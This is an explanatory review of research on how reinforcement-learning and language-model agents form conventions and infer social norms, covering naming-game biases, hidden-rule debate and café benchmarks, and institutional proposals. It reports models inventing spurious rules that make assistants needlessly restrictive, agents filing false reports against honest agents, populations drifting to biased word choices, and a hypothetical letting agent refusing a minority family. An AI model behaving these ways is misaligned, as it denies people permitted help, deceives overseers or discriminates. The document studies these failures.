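*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies such a conflict in an earlier and larger version of *Allelopathic Harvest*. Twenty-four agents share 685 berry plants in five colours. As in the later version, the field is most productive when it is all one colour, and a berry of an agent's favourite colour is worth twice as much to it as any other. Agents can zap a neighbour out of the game for 200 steps, but zapping itself earns no reward.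 The agents are "model-free", so they learn from experience which actions bring reward but can't plan by predicting consequences.

When every plant started out yellow, four equal factions with different favourite colours soon learned to stop planting and zapping, and they ate as many berries as the game allows. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they mostly left a yellow field unchanged.

To see why, suppose a colour's total yield grows with the cube of its share of the plants. An agent that turns a tenth of a yellow field red cuts the yellow yield from 1 to 0.729 and gets a red yield of 0.001. If agents share all berries equally, the agent benefits only if it values a red berry at more than 271 times a yellow one. Even if it ate all the red berries and a twenty-fourth of the yellow ones, it would have to value red about 11 times as much as yellow, whereas the ratio in the game is 2.

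Getting to a uniform field is harder. When the field began with equal numbers of all five colours and every agent had the same favourite, the agents spread that colour to about 58% of the plants and then stopped. Beyond that point each agent did better by eating than by planting, so free-riding kept the colour from spreading further even though they all wanted it. Four equal factions did worst, because they also competed over which colour to spread.

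Groups were more likely to converge when one faction was large, although a large faction didn't guarantee it. In one long run with factions of 11, 5, 4 and 4, the group converged on red, the colour the largest faction preferred. Every faction planted its own favourite at first. Then the blue faction, and later the yellow one, began to plant red, and total planting fell.

The other 13 agents earned less than the red faction, but probably no less than they would have without a convention. With the cubic yields above and red at 58%, an agent that prefers another colour would earn about four times what it would from an even mix, and an agent that prefers red would earn about eight times what it would from an even mix.

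Irrelevant features could also decide the outcome. With four equal factions, the agents settled on the colour that the experimenters had made brighter, apparently because brighter berries have a larger effect on the agents' visual networks. Groups also converged more fully when the experimenters disabled zapping, so this convention didn't depend on punishment.

Agents that learn this way are slow to change. In another test, the experimenters drew each episode's 24 players at random from 12 networks, so the most common taste could differ from one episode to the next. The agents never learned to adjust their planting to each episode's mix of players. A newcomer to an established group would need to learn faster.

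### Inferring rules from what others do

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan give the newcomer a list of 68 candidate rules. These include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and obligations, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30% dirty. The newcomer starts by giving each rule a 5% chance of being in force. It assumes that the others share one set of rules, know them, and otherwise pursue their own interests, so it treats someone passing up an obvious gain as evidence of a rule.

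The newcomer updates its belief in each rule separately, using Bayes' rule:

P(rule | act) = P(act | rule) P(rule) / [P(act | rule) P(rule) + P(act | no rule) (1 − P(rule))]

The agent calculates the probability of an action by assuming that others choose each action with probability proportional to *e*^*Q*, where *Q* is the action's expected value minus any penalty for breaking the rule.

In a simplified case with the experiment's settings, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition brings an internal penalty of 1. An experienced agent stands beside an apple on someone else's land and can take it or walk on. If no rule forbids taking it, taking is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so the agent walks on with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27. If a rule forbids it, both actions are worth 0 and the probability is 0.5.

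The newcomer sees the agent walk on. Its belief in the rule rises from 0.05 to

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09.

After five such observations the belief is about 0.54, and after ten it is 0.96, above the 0.95 threshold at which the newcomer starts to comply. With these numbers, the belief tends to rise despite occasional theft, as long as agents leave more than about 38% of the apples they could steal. The newcomer learns nothing about the rule from an agent that has no apple within reach.

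### Fast learning, turnover and convergence

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan first put one newcomer among three experienced agents that followed five rules. After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83% of the rules on average. Model-free learners need millions of steps to learn norms, but the comparison is uneven because the newcomer starts with a model of its world, sees everything the others do, and has the correct rules on its list of possible rules.

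The newcomer also learned rules that nobody was following. Only 32% of the rules it accepted were among the five, which implies about nine false ones. Some false rules, such as a duty to clean the river at a slightly different level of dirt, overlapped with real ones. Others came from coincidence. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden at those times. It also missed the farmers' duty to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them, and the newcomer often took failures to pay as a sign that no such duty existed.

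The next experiment tested whether rules survive when the population changes. Six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even with lifespans of 50 steps. Obligations often disappeared, and even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve them. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a novice might have just one agent to learn it from. Every ten steps, agents also chose again at random which rules to follow, weighted by how strongly they believed in each, and they sometimes abandoned a task halfway. This gave the others less evidence that the obligation existed.

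In the final experiment, which produced the silly norms mentioned earlier, three agents began with no shared rules and converged on some within 300 steps. The process was much like the bandwagon effect in the Classifier Norm Model. In 8 of 13 runs, the rules included a useful duty for one role to clean the river. In 8 runs, not necessarily the same ones, they included a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, which would stop anyone from walking over to clean it. In 6 runs, agents came to believe that they shouldn't move while facing east.

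### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions without a list of candidate rules or any training on the task. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They paired 24 copies of a model at random. The two agents in a pair each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger population.

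For three of the four models tested, populations agreed on a single letter by round 15, while those of the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

In a simpler game with two letters, Q and M, no model showed a significant preference on its first move, but most populations strongly favoured M. Flint Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had settled on one letter and added agents committed to the other. They looked for the smallest committed group that could convert everyone else.

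| Model | M on first move | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be chance, since 40 flips of a fair coin split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time. The other three models clearly have a collective bias, a preference that appears only when agents interact.

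With Llama 3.1, the bias toward M comes from how agents choose after repeated failures. After one failure, an agent almost always switches to its partner's letter. After two failures in which it tried both letters, it switches to M 85% of the time if its last partner played M, but to Q only 45% of the time if its last partner played Q. An unbiased agent would switch at the same rate in both cases. The difference puts M slightly ahead, so matches on M become more common, and the agents that match on M keep playing it.

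Testing a model on its own can give the wrong idea of what a population will do. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested 11 pairs of words and found that interaction could reverse a model's preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger populations were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. Above a certain size, populations that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

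The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on which alternative it promotes. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this threshold for every pair among eight words. In populations of agents running one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some replacements happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible for a committed group of any size.

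### Is it really negotiation?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that these conventions might not be emergent. In their view, consensus is trivial because agents whose words match keep using that word. The models may also recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond to the idea that the models replay a remembered result. They argue that if agents simply kept the first word that worked, different pairs would get stuck on different words. When asked, the models said they were playing against a single opponent, so they don't seem to recognise a game about populations. Committed minorities can also overturn a consensus, which shouldn't happen if agents are following a fixed script. This is a good response, but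 it doesn't rule out that training gives all copies of a model the same leanings, which could make agreement easier.

A later test suggests that such leanings matter. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 open-weight models, 10 of which formed conventions. At first, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent instead got its own random order, seven of the eight models tested still converged every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, so agents can negotiate when they lose a shared cue. They were still at least twice as fast as a standard simulation without language models. Bin Tareaf attributes this speed to a shared preference for certain names. Shared order can't explain the results of the 2024 experiments, which already shuffled the list.

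Convention formation is fragile in some models. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when a sentence described each agent's persona, but in none when a table gave the same information. In the seven models that yielded a threshold, the smallest minority that overturned a convention was 20%, 30% or 40% of the population, compared with 21–25% in experiments with people. The difference from people may be smaller than it looks, because minority sizes were tested in steps of ten percentage points, so a threshold of 25% would be recorded as 30%.

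### Knowing a norm and wanting to follow it

The naming game can't show whether a model has any inclination of its own to follow a norm, because the prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points, and matching its partner earns points. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that even with this instruction, agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to hurt it.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes between expecting others to do something and expecting them to think it should be done. Köster and colleagues point out that conventions need only the first expectation. An agent that plants red because everyone else does needs no view about what others approve of. Following a norm against littering requires more, since an agent could predict perfectly what its group condemns and still litter.

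The Bayesian model uses separate numbers for an agent's belief that a rule exists and its motive to follow it. Suppose an agent is certain that taking a neighbour's apple is forbidden. If its internal penalty for breaking the rule is 3, taking an apple worth 1 would make it 2 points worse off, so it leaves the apple alone. If the penalty is 0.5, it takes the apple and gains half a point. The experiments set the penalty in advance, so they show that agents can learn what a norm requires, but not how they would acquire a motive to follow it.

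The motives of the existing members also affect what newcomers can learn. If experienced agents know a rule but ignore it whenever that increases their reward, the newcomer sees them take the apples and concludes that there is no rule. Sanctions could help, since they provide evidence of the rule and a reason to obey it, but the experiments didn't include them.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explicitly set aside the question of motivation, partly because they think it matters less for machines, since "we can often design them to want to comply with norms". That is true of their own agents, whose penalty is a number in the code. A language model has no such number to set, so its developers have to train it to comply, and they can't tell whether the training worked from how well it predicts what a group will condemn.

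## Whether language-model agents can learn a community's rules

Gillian Hadfield and her collaborators use the term "normative competence" for what a newcomer needs to fit into an unfamiliar group. As *NormGym* summarises it, a competent agent detects sanctions, works out which behaviour provoked them, and adjusts both its own conduct and how it sanctions others.

Knowing a lot of norms is different from normative competence, the ability to work out a community's rules from people's reactions. Language models are trained on many descriptions of queues, funerals and shared kitchens, and most tests of their social knowledge cover familiar cases like these. A model can answer that jumping a queue is rude without ever having worked out a rule this way. It would need normative competence to discover that the microwave queue in a particular office starts on the left.

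Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems understand what people mean "much better than we thought they would" back when the early arguments about alignment were new. They think the designers of a cleaning robot that runs on a language model don't need to spell out every common-sense limit, because they can tell it to behave like a human janitor.

Language-model agents can plausibly learn norms that many people have written about. But a new janitor also has to learn rules that nobody has written down, such as which tenant wants the bins left outside. This gap matters under Leibo and colleagues' own theory, which holds that norms are often arbitrary and differ between communities.

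### A debate with a hidden entry rule

*Reading the Room*, a preprint from October 2026, tests whether models can learn such local rules. Three language-model agents discuss 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are established members running on GPT-5 Nano, and the third is a newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. Each agent first answers alone, then exchanges reasoning with the others and revises its answer over several rounds. The newcomer's accuracy improves considerably when it can read what the members write.

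The members always share their reasoning with each other. They share it with the newcomer only if its last message followed a hidden rule, and otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer can't tell from this reply which rule it broke, or even that a rule exists. Many human sanctions are similar, as when people stop replying to someone without explaining why.

Each run uses one of 48 rules. Thirty-eight are instructions about form, such as including a check mark, writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with a farewell. Most of these are in the style of an existing test of instruction-following. The other ten use invented words. For example, a message might have to open with "gramblix" or use "drendal" in place of "and". Models' training data contains many check marks and farewells, but no information about which rule this group enforces.

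At first the newcomer mostly watches the members talk. It always takes part in the last round of each debate, and its probability of taking part in each earlier round rises from zero to one over the 50 questions.

### Memory alone and four modules

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt contained a record of its last ten discussions, including its own messages and the replies it received. The newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30%, much lower than when the members shared their reasoning unconditionally. This version largely failed to follow the rules even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model.

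The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the members see it. The module can run on a different model from the newcomer. They tried four designs:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Reads past transcripts and edits the draft to resemble them, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Summarises the rule in one or two sentences, then edits the draft to fit |
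| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal, states a rule, and revises it as evidence comes in |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly that member enforces it, then combines these estimates into one rule |

Modules raised rule-following substantially, and *Reading the Room* concludes that a newcomer needs this kind of architecture. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the modules also came with better instructions. The memory-only prompt doesn't mention a rule and only asks the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others avoid it. The prompts for three of the modules state that the group has a hidden norm or criterion, and the Theory of Mind prompt adds that small tokens, symbols and punctuation deserve special attention. Mentioning a hidden norm in the memory-only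 prompt might have closed part of the gap. This wouldn't make the test unrealistic, because people who join a new group usually know that it will have unwritten rules.

### Which rules the agents followed

The model inside the module made a large difference. These are the average percentages of messages that followed the rule:

| Model inside the module | All rules | Rules that require one insertion | Rules about repeating a word |
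|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 83.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 51.9 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.5 | 46.7 | 15.3 |

Direct Edit did best of the four modules, averaging 61%. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model, at 63% with Gemma, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen, probably because a wrong summary spoils every edit that relies on it. More elaborate reasoning about other minds hardly helped. In a smaller test with Qwen and six of the rules, the Theory of Mind module followed the rule 20.0% of the time. Adding estimates of what the members thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1%, but also raised the number of calls to the model per update from five to seven.

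Agents were best at following rules to insert a symbol or fixed phrase, which they did 61% of the time on average. They followed rules that governed the whole message 32% of the time on average. When a rule set a minimum number of uses for a word, agents complied in 42% of messages, but when it set an exact number, they complied in only 17%. They replaced "and" with "drendal" in 15% of messages, but used the invented word "frim" at least three times, as another rule required, in 63%.

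These percentages measure execution as well as learning. An agent might know that "and" should become "drendal" and still miss a replacement. The averages also include messages from the first few questions, when the newcomer has had little chance to learn. An agent that worked out the rule after ten questions and then never broke it would score about 80%.

Other failures are harder to interpret. With Direct Edit, Qwen opened 62% of its messages with "gramblix" when the rule required that word, but only 2% with "zorbax" when the rule required that one. *Reading the Room* suggests that how a model splits words into tokens, the templates it has learned and the examples it saw may matter as much as the rule's complexity. Some prompts also conflict with the rules. The Contrastive module's editing prompt specifies plain text "with no special characters", though about a third of the rules require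 a symbol or emoji. The Theory of Mind prompt instructs the model to ignore differences in length, though some rules limit length.

The choice of rules may also affect the averages. A table in the appendix covers 23 rules that aren't among the 48. Agents followed 19 of these at most 3% of the time, but followed each of the 48 more than 4% of the time. The paper describes the 48 as randomly sampled, but a random sample of all the rules in the table would be very unlikely to produce this split. The reported averages are too high if the extra rules had full trials, though their low rates would be only weak evidence of this if they came from a few trials in weaker set-ups.

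### Copying the wrong things

The next experiment gave individual members harmless quirks. The rule might be to include a smiley face, while one member also writes in lowercase and another often uses exclamation marks. Nobody enforces the quirks, so a competent newcomer should learn the smiley face and ignore the rest. Developmental psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions "over-imitation", as when a child taps the lid of a box before opening it because an adult did.

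Agents that followed the rule more often also copied more quirks, and in many set-ups agents copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. Agents with the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which are designed to give more weight to sanctions, copied quirks somewhat less.

Copying a quirk can be sensible when the penalty for doing so is small. Suppose that access to the members' reasoning is worth 10 points, adding a star loses 0.1 points, and the newcomer thinks there is a one in five chance that the star is required. Leaving it out saves 0.1 points but loses 2 on average. The newcomer should keep adding stars until it thinks the chance is below 1%. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that research on norms among language models should measure the agents' expectations as well as their behaviour. That matters here because an agent that adds a star as a precaution looks the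 same as one that believes the group requires it.

Three of the modules write down the rule they have inferred, and these descriptions suggest that the modules were mistaken, not just cautious. In one run, the true rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified it, but its description also required every response to include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It gave each a purpose, such as using stars for secondary points in lists. In another run, where the rule was to include a star, the Contrastive module inferred that the rule was to say "velmish". More accurate descriptions didn't reliably come with less copying.

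This is roughly what Leibo and colleagues' theory would predict for a system that completes patterns, because a quirk that appears in half the transcripts is a pattern whether or not anyone enforces it. Direct Edit, which followed rules best, only continues patterns. But in the theory, a norm is a pattern that sanctions support, so completing patterns will not separate norms from habits unless the model gives the sanctions enough weight.

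### The 200-word limit

The researchers gave members long quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They also limited the newcomer to 200 words, so that copying a quirk would leave less room for anything else, and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A sonnet takes up roughly half of the 200 words. An agent that understood which behaviour earned it a reply would leave out the sonnet and still follow the rule.

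Instead, accuracy and rule-following both fell sharply with nearly every combination of module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half with every module. *Reading the Room* concludes that the agents kept copying even though doing so put them at a disadvantage, because the set-ups that had copied most before the limit lost the most under it.

That reading is reasonable, but the experiment changed more than the burden of copying. The newcomer's standard prompt already asked for fewer than 200 words, so the main change may have been the long quirks rather than the limit. Long quirks, such as a sonnet or a list of twelve steps, also fill the transcripts the module learns from and make a small symbol easier to overlook. A condition with long quirks and no limit would show how much of the drop the limit caused.

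*Reading the Room* contrasts the models with children. Studies it cites found that young children often copy unnecessary actions because they take them to be norms, so this over-imitation can be an early sign of normative competence. But in a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant losing something material. The contrast is therefore in how models and children respond to the drawbacks of copying, not in whether they copy. It is suggestive, but the two groups faced different tasks and different drawbacks. A child can feel the loss of giving something up, whereas a model has to work out from its instructions that a sonnet will leave no room for the answer.

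### When sanctions reveal more

An earlier experiment made the sanctions much easier to interpret. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) placed a GPT-4 agent in a village where everyone is supposed to harvest the same fruit. One or more chieftains announce which fruit that is, but the villagers may ignore some of them, so the newcomer has to find out which chieftains the villagers follow. The villagers' behaviour is scripted, and they criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit.

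Before the agent chooses a fruit, its module queries the language model about whether the villagers would criticise the choice and whether each chieftain would. The module gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the villagers'. In a simple version of this method, a chieftain's weight halves with each wrong prediction, so an eighth is left after three.

When the villagers ignored the only chieftain, the agent with the module learned to do the same if there were five villagers, but not if there was only one. An agent without the module often kept obeying the chieftain despite the criticism. When there were several chieftains and the villagers followed one of them, the agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit.

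The results come from only three repetitions of each trial. The task is also easier than the one under debate, because the newcomer chooses between authorities who state their rules openly, and critics may name the chieftain it has disobeyed. Sarkar and colleagues therefore show that a model can use clear criticism to decide whom to follow, but not that it can infer an unstated rule from silence.

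*NormGym* falls between the two. A newcomer agent spends 200 steps in a simulated café where residents follow one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as leaving by the left door or queueing in a zigzag. A red cross marks anyone who breaks the rule, so the newcomer can see who broke it and when, but not what the rule is. After each step, it writes down its best guess at the rule. *NormGym* then keeps the final guess unchanged and tests the agent in new situations where the shortest route to its goal breaks the rule.

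| Agent | Goals reached (%) | Tests finished without a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3 | 24.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 49.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 38.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 99.7 | 90.7 |

The last row separates learning a rule from following it, which the main debate results don't. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely broke a rule it knew, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule. Human participants reached 88%, but that figure uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so a typical person would probably do worse.

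Ordinary reinforcement learners trained from scratch on each rule for a million steps passed at most 13% of the tests in the café. The three leading language models did far better after 200 steps, which suggests that general knowledge can help even with rules a model has never seen. The smaller language models did worse than the reinforcement learners.

### Would larger models do better?

*Reading the Room* says that the gap it finds is "not merely a byproduct of insufficient prompting or scale", but its evidence is thin. The newcomer is a small model, although this matters less when a larger one edits its messages. The detailed results compare three models inside the modules, and these models differ in training as well as size. Claude Sonnet failed in the memory-only version, whose prompt never mentioned a rule. All the debates used questions from one benchmark. Gemma 4 31B also followed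 the rules almost twice as often as the other two models, which is some reason to expect better models to learn rules better. The stronger argument against scale is that better rule-following came with more copying, so a larger model might only be better at copying.

*NormGym* gives some evidence against that. The researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave every resident a pointless habit, such as pausing after each step. The model kept its perfect score on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the two rules that forbade using a door, and in one case it took the residents' pauses as signs of a rule about queueing. This test is harder than the debate in one respect, because every resident shared the habit. But the red cross made violations much easier to identify, and the score counted only completed tasks and broken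 rules, so a model that copied the pauses could still pass.

The table above also suggests that larger models learn rules better, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because the small models often failed to reach their goals at all. Their low scores therefore don't show much about how well they learn rules. The three leading models offer a more informative comparison because they were all good at reaching their goals. Claude Opus 5 passed more than twice as many tests as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ability to learn rules varies considerably even among models that can do the basic task.

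Strong models still inferred rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were spurious, including a ban on standing in certain areas. The Bayesian newcomer described earlier made the same kind of mistake. Such rules may do little harm in a café, but they could make an assistant needlessly restrictive.

The models also learned very little from watching others. Their guesses improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it must keep its distance from residents in a different group. It saw other residents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the idea only after it next broke the real rule itself. Most human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on that and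 their own mistakes.

Training helped only modestly. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the rule. It then passed 13.7% of tests on new rules of the same general kind, up from zero, but it still hardly changed its guesses after watching others. A larger model might benefit more. For now, the agents learn a rule mainly by breaking it. That is acceptable for a rule about the shape of a queue, but not when a single violation could injure a patient.

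## Who decides what counts as a violation, and what happens when the norm is bad

An agent that could look up what a group forbids wouldn't have to break a rule to discover it. But somebody has to decide what is forbidden, and the simulations mostly don't address who decides. Köster and colleagues chose the forbidden berries themselves, and in the Classifier Norm Model the rules arose from accidents early in training. In practice, the people who build a system usually decide. For example, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) describes its test worlds as "tuned to Western ideals of normative social behavior".

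Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell do not want developers to keep deciding what counts as a violation. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes public institutions that would tell AI agents how a community classifies an action.

### Why a written list falls short

Developers already survey the public about how models should behave, and some write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The essay explains why this isn't enough by extending the 2018 argument about contracts, in which the community's norms fill gaps in the principal's instructions. Norms and laws have gaps too. A rule has to be general to be useful, but someone with authority often has to decide how it applies to a particular case. A model could correctly state every existing law and still be unable to predict how a court will rule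 next month, or whether anyone will act on the ruling.

In the essay, a hypothetical AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer based on price, quality and reliability. One supplier has won a court judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants to be paid before it delivers again. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group. One community might want the agent to avoid that salesperson's firm, while another might consider his opinions irrelevant to business. Both could cite the same principles of free speech and equal respect.

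In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield calls taking a model's values from such documents "the wrong way to think about alignment". The argument that these documents have gaps supports a weaker conclusion. National constitutions have gaps too, and countries keep the text and add courts to deal with them. A developer could likewise keep a model's constitution and revise it as cases come up. The remaining objection is about legitimacy, since developers, as Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues put it in *Altared Environments*, have no standing to choose norms for everyone else.

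### What keeps an institution in authority

A classification institution gives a group a single answer about which acts deserve punishment. In a small band of foragers, conversation and mockery may be enough to produce that answer. Larger groups disagree more about what is wrong, so they need an identifiable body, such as a court or council, to decide.

Members will punish what this body condemns only if the body has what Hadfield and Weingast call "legal attributes", such as stability, generality, clarity, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. In their model of a seller and two buyers, a scheme that favours one buyer loses the other's support, and if the scheme is unclear, neither buyer can be sure that the other will join a boycott. The attributes also make orderly change possible. When a legislature starts to require seat belts, people adopt the new rule together because they still rely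 on the same body to decide what counts as a violation.

Lawyers value these attributes as parts of the rule of law, but the essay justifies them because they contribute to stability. By that reasoning, an institution only has to satisfy the people it needs for enforcement. A legislature elected by a white majority could pass segregation laws that were clear and lasted for decades, because the people those laws harmed had little power to withhold enforcement. A strict reading of neutrality might rule such laws out. The essay also requires a democratic institution to respect everyone's equal worth and answer to the people it governs, but this doesn't follow from the model of enforcement.

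### Certificates, ratings and juries

The essay would adapt three existing institutions for AI agents and create a new one:

| Institution | What it does now | What it could do for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Confirms that a website is genuine | Confirm an agent's identity and its compliance with a standard, and revoke the certificate after a breach |
| Reputation network | Collects ratings of sellers and drivers | Track an agent's conduct so that others can refuse to deal with it |
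| Hash registry | Lists digital fingerprints of known child abuse images so that platforms can block them | Help agents recognise other material a community rejects |
| Model Specification Institution | Doesn't exist yet | Maintain a community's standards and rule on unclear cases |

A Model Specification Institution would convene citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries, with members chosen by democratic procedures. They would write a document setting out the community's standards and produce examples for training. An agent that met an unclear case while working could ask for a ruling from a human jury or a prediction of the jury's ruling. The institution would regularly check these predictions against real verdicts.

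In one of the essay's examples, a retailers' trade association sets up such an institution to commit its members' agents to resisting political pressure. Joining is voluntary, which respects the retailers' freedom, but suppliers and customers have to live with the standard too, and a trade association has little reason to give them a vote. For matters that a political community won't leave to choice, the essay proposes laws and a state-run institution.

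A more practical weakness of ratings is that agents can file false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, half of the agents came from models trained on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the simulated markets they later competed in. In two of the three environments, these agents filed so many false reports that removing every reported agent eliminated honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. The best alternative tracked each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports increasingly heavily. It wrongly removed half as many honest agents while catching the same share of dishonest ones.

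Agents may also react to institutions differently than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a public-goods game. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but the models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less when they could punish. *Avalon-M1* found the opposite for its model, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the game. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that researchers should test institutions directly on AI populations, and offers MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents, as one place to do this.

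### An altar in the berry field

*Altared Environments* tests an institution that learning agents can see. The agents play a version of *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which half of them again prefer red berries and half prefer green. Trivedi and colleagues set up three conditions:

- With a hidden rule, an agent gains 10 points for firing at anyone who isn't planting red and loses 10 for firing at someone who is. It can learn the rule only from these rewards.
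- With an altar, the rewards are the same, but a patch at the centre of the map displays red berries. An agent that steps on it carries the image in its memory.
- With free sanctioning, there is no rule, and firing neither earns nor loses the shooter anything.

In every condition, the target loses 10 points.

Groups with free sanctioning never settled on a colour. In the other two conditions, trained groups had planted more than 95% of the field in one colour by the middle of an episode. The groups with an altar earned more throughout training, not counting the rewards and losses for punishing, and had fewer free-riders. They also punished more violators as training went on, whereas agents with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing.

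Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that the agents learned to connect the image with the rewards for punishing. But the altar always showed red and the rule always favoured red, so agents could learn nothing about the rule from the image that they couldn't learn from the rewards. A control group with an irrelevant picture at the centre would show whether the altar's content mattered. A better test of an institution would be to change the altar to green and see whether agents follow, but *Altared Environments* leaves that to future work. The experimenters also tied the rewards to the altar, so it could never lose its authority, whereas an ignored chieftain did lose its authority in the experiment by Sarkar and colleagues.

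### Learning an unjust rule

Under the altar's rule, agents that prefer green earn half as many points per berry as the others, and the agents enforce it anyway. Enforcement would also support much worse rules, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson noted in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. A machine that learns which acts people punish will learn their unjust norms along with their useful ones, just as the Classifier Norm Model learned to enforce a blue-berry norm.

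*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives racial segregation and the exclusion of women from voting as examples of norms that majorities once supported. Letting a robot's users vote on its norms would not have ruled these out, because most users would probably have voted to keep them. Letting experts choose the norms instead risks paternalism. For instance, a robot that refuses commands containing swear words imposes someone else's idea of good manners on its user.

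A norm can also persist when most people privately reject it, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. In the 1970s, Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict segregation, which only a minority favoured. People who keep quiet to avoid trouble look like supporters to anyone who learns from public behaviour, and a robot that copies them makes the norm look even more popular. Confidential surveys would help, because people may admit in private to views they hide from their neighbours.

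### A letting agent in a divided town

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to choose tenants. Local landlords expect agencies to keep families from a certain minority out of the best streets, and they take their business away from agencies that don't. National law forbids this discrimination, but the authorities rarely investigate. A family from the minority applies for a flat in one of those streets. With invented figures:

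| Decision | Possible sanction | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the family | Landlords withdraw business worth 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Refuse the family | A fine of 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |

An agent that only tries to avoid sanctions refuses the family. An agent built like the Classifier Norm Model might do more harm. Its record would contain many punishments of agencies that obeyed the law and very few of agencies that broke it. It would therefore learn to classify accepting the family as the violation, and would receive internal reward for joining the boycott.

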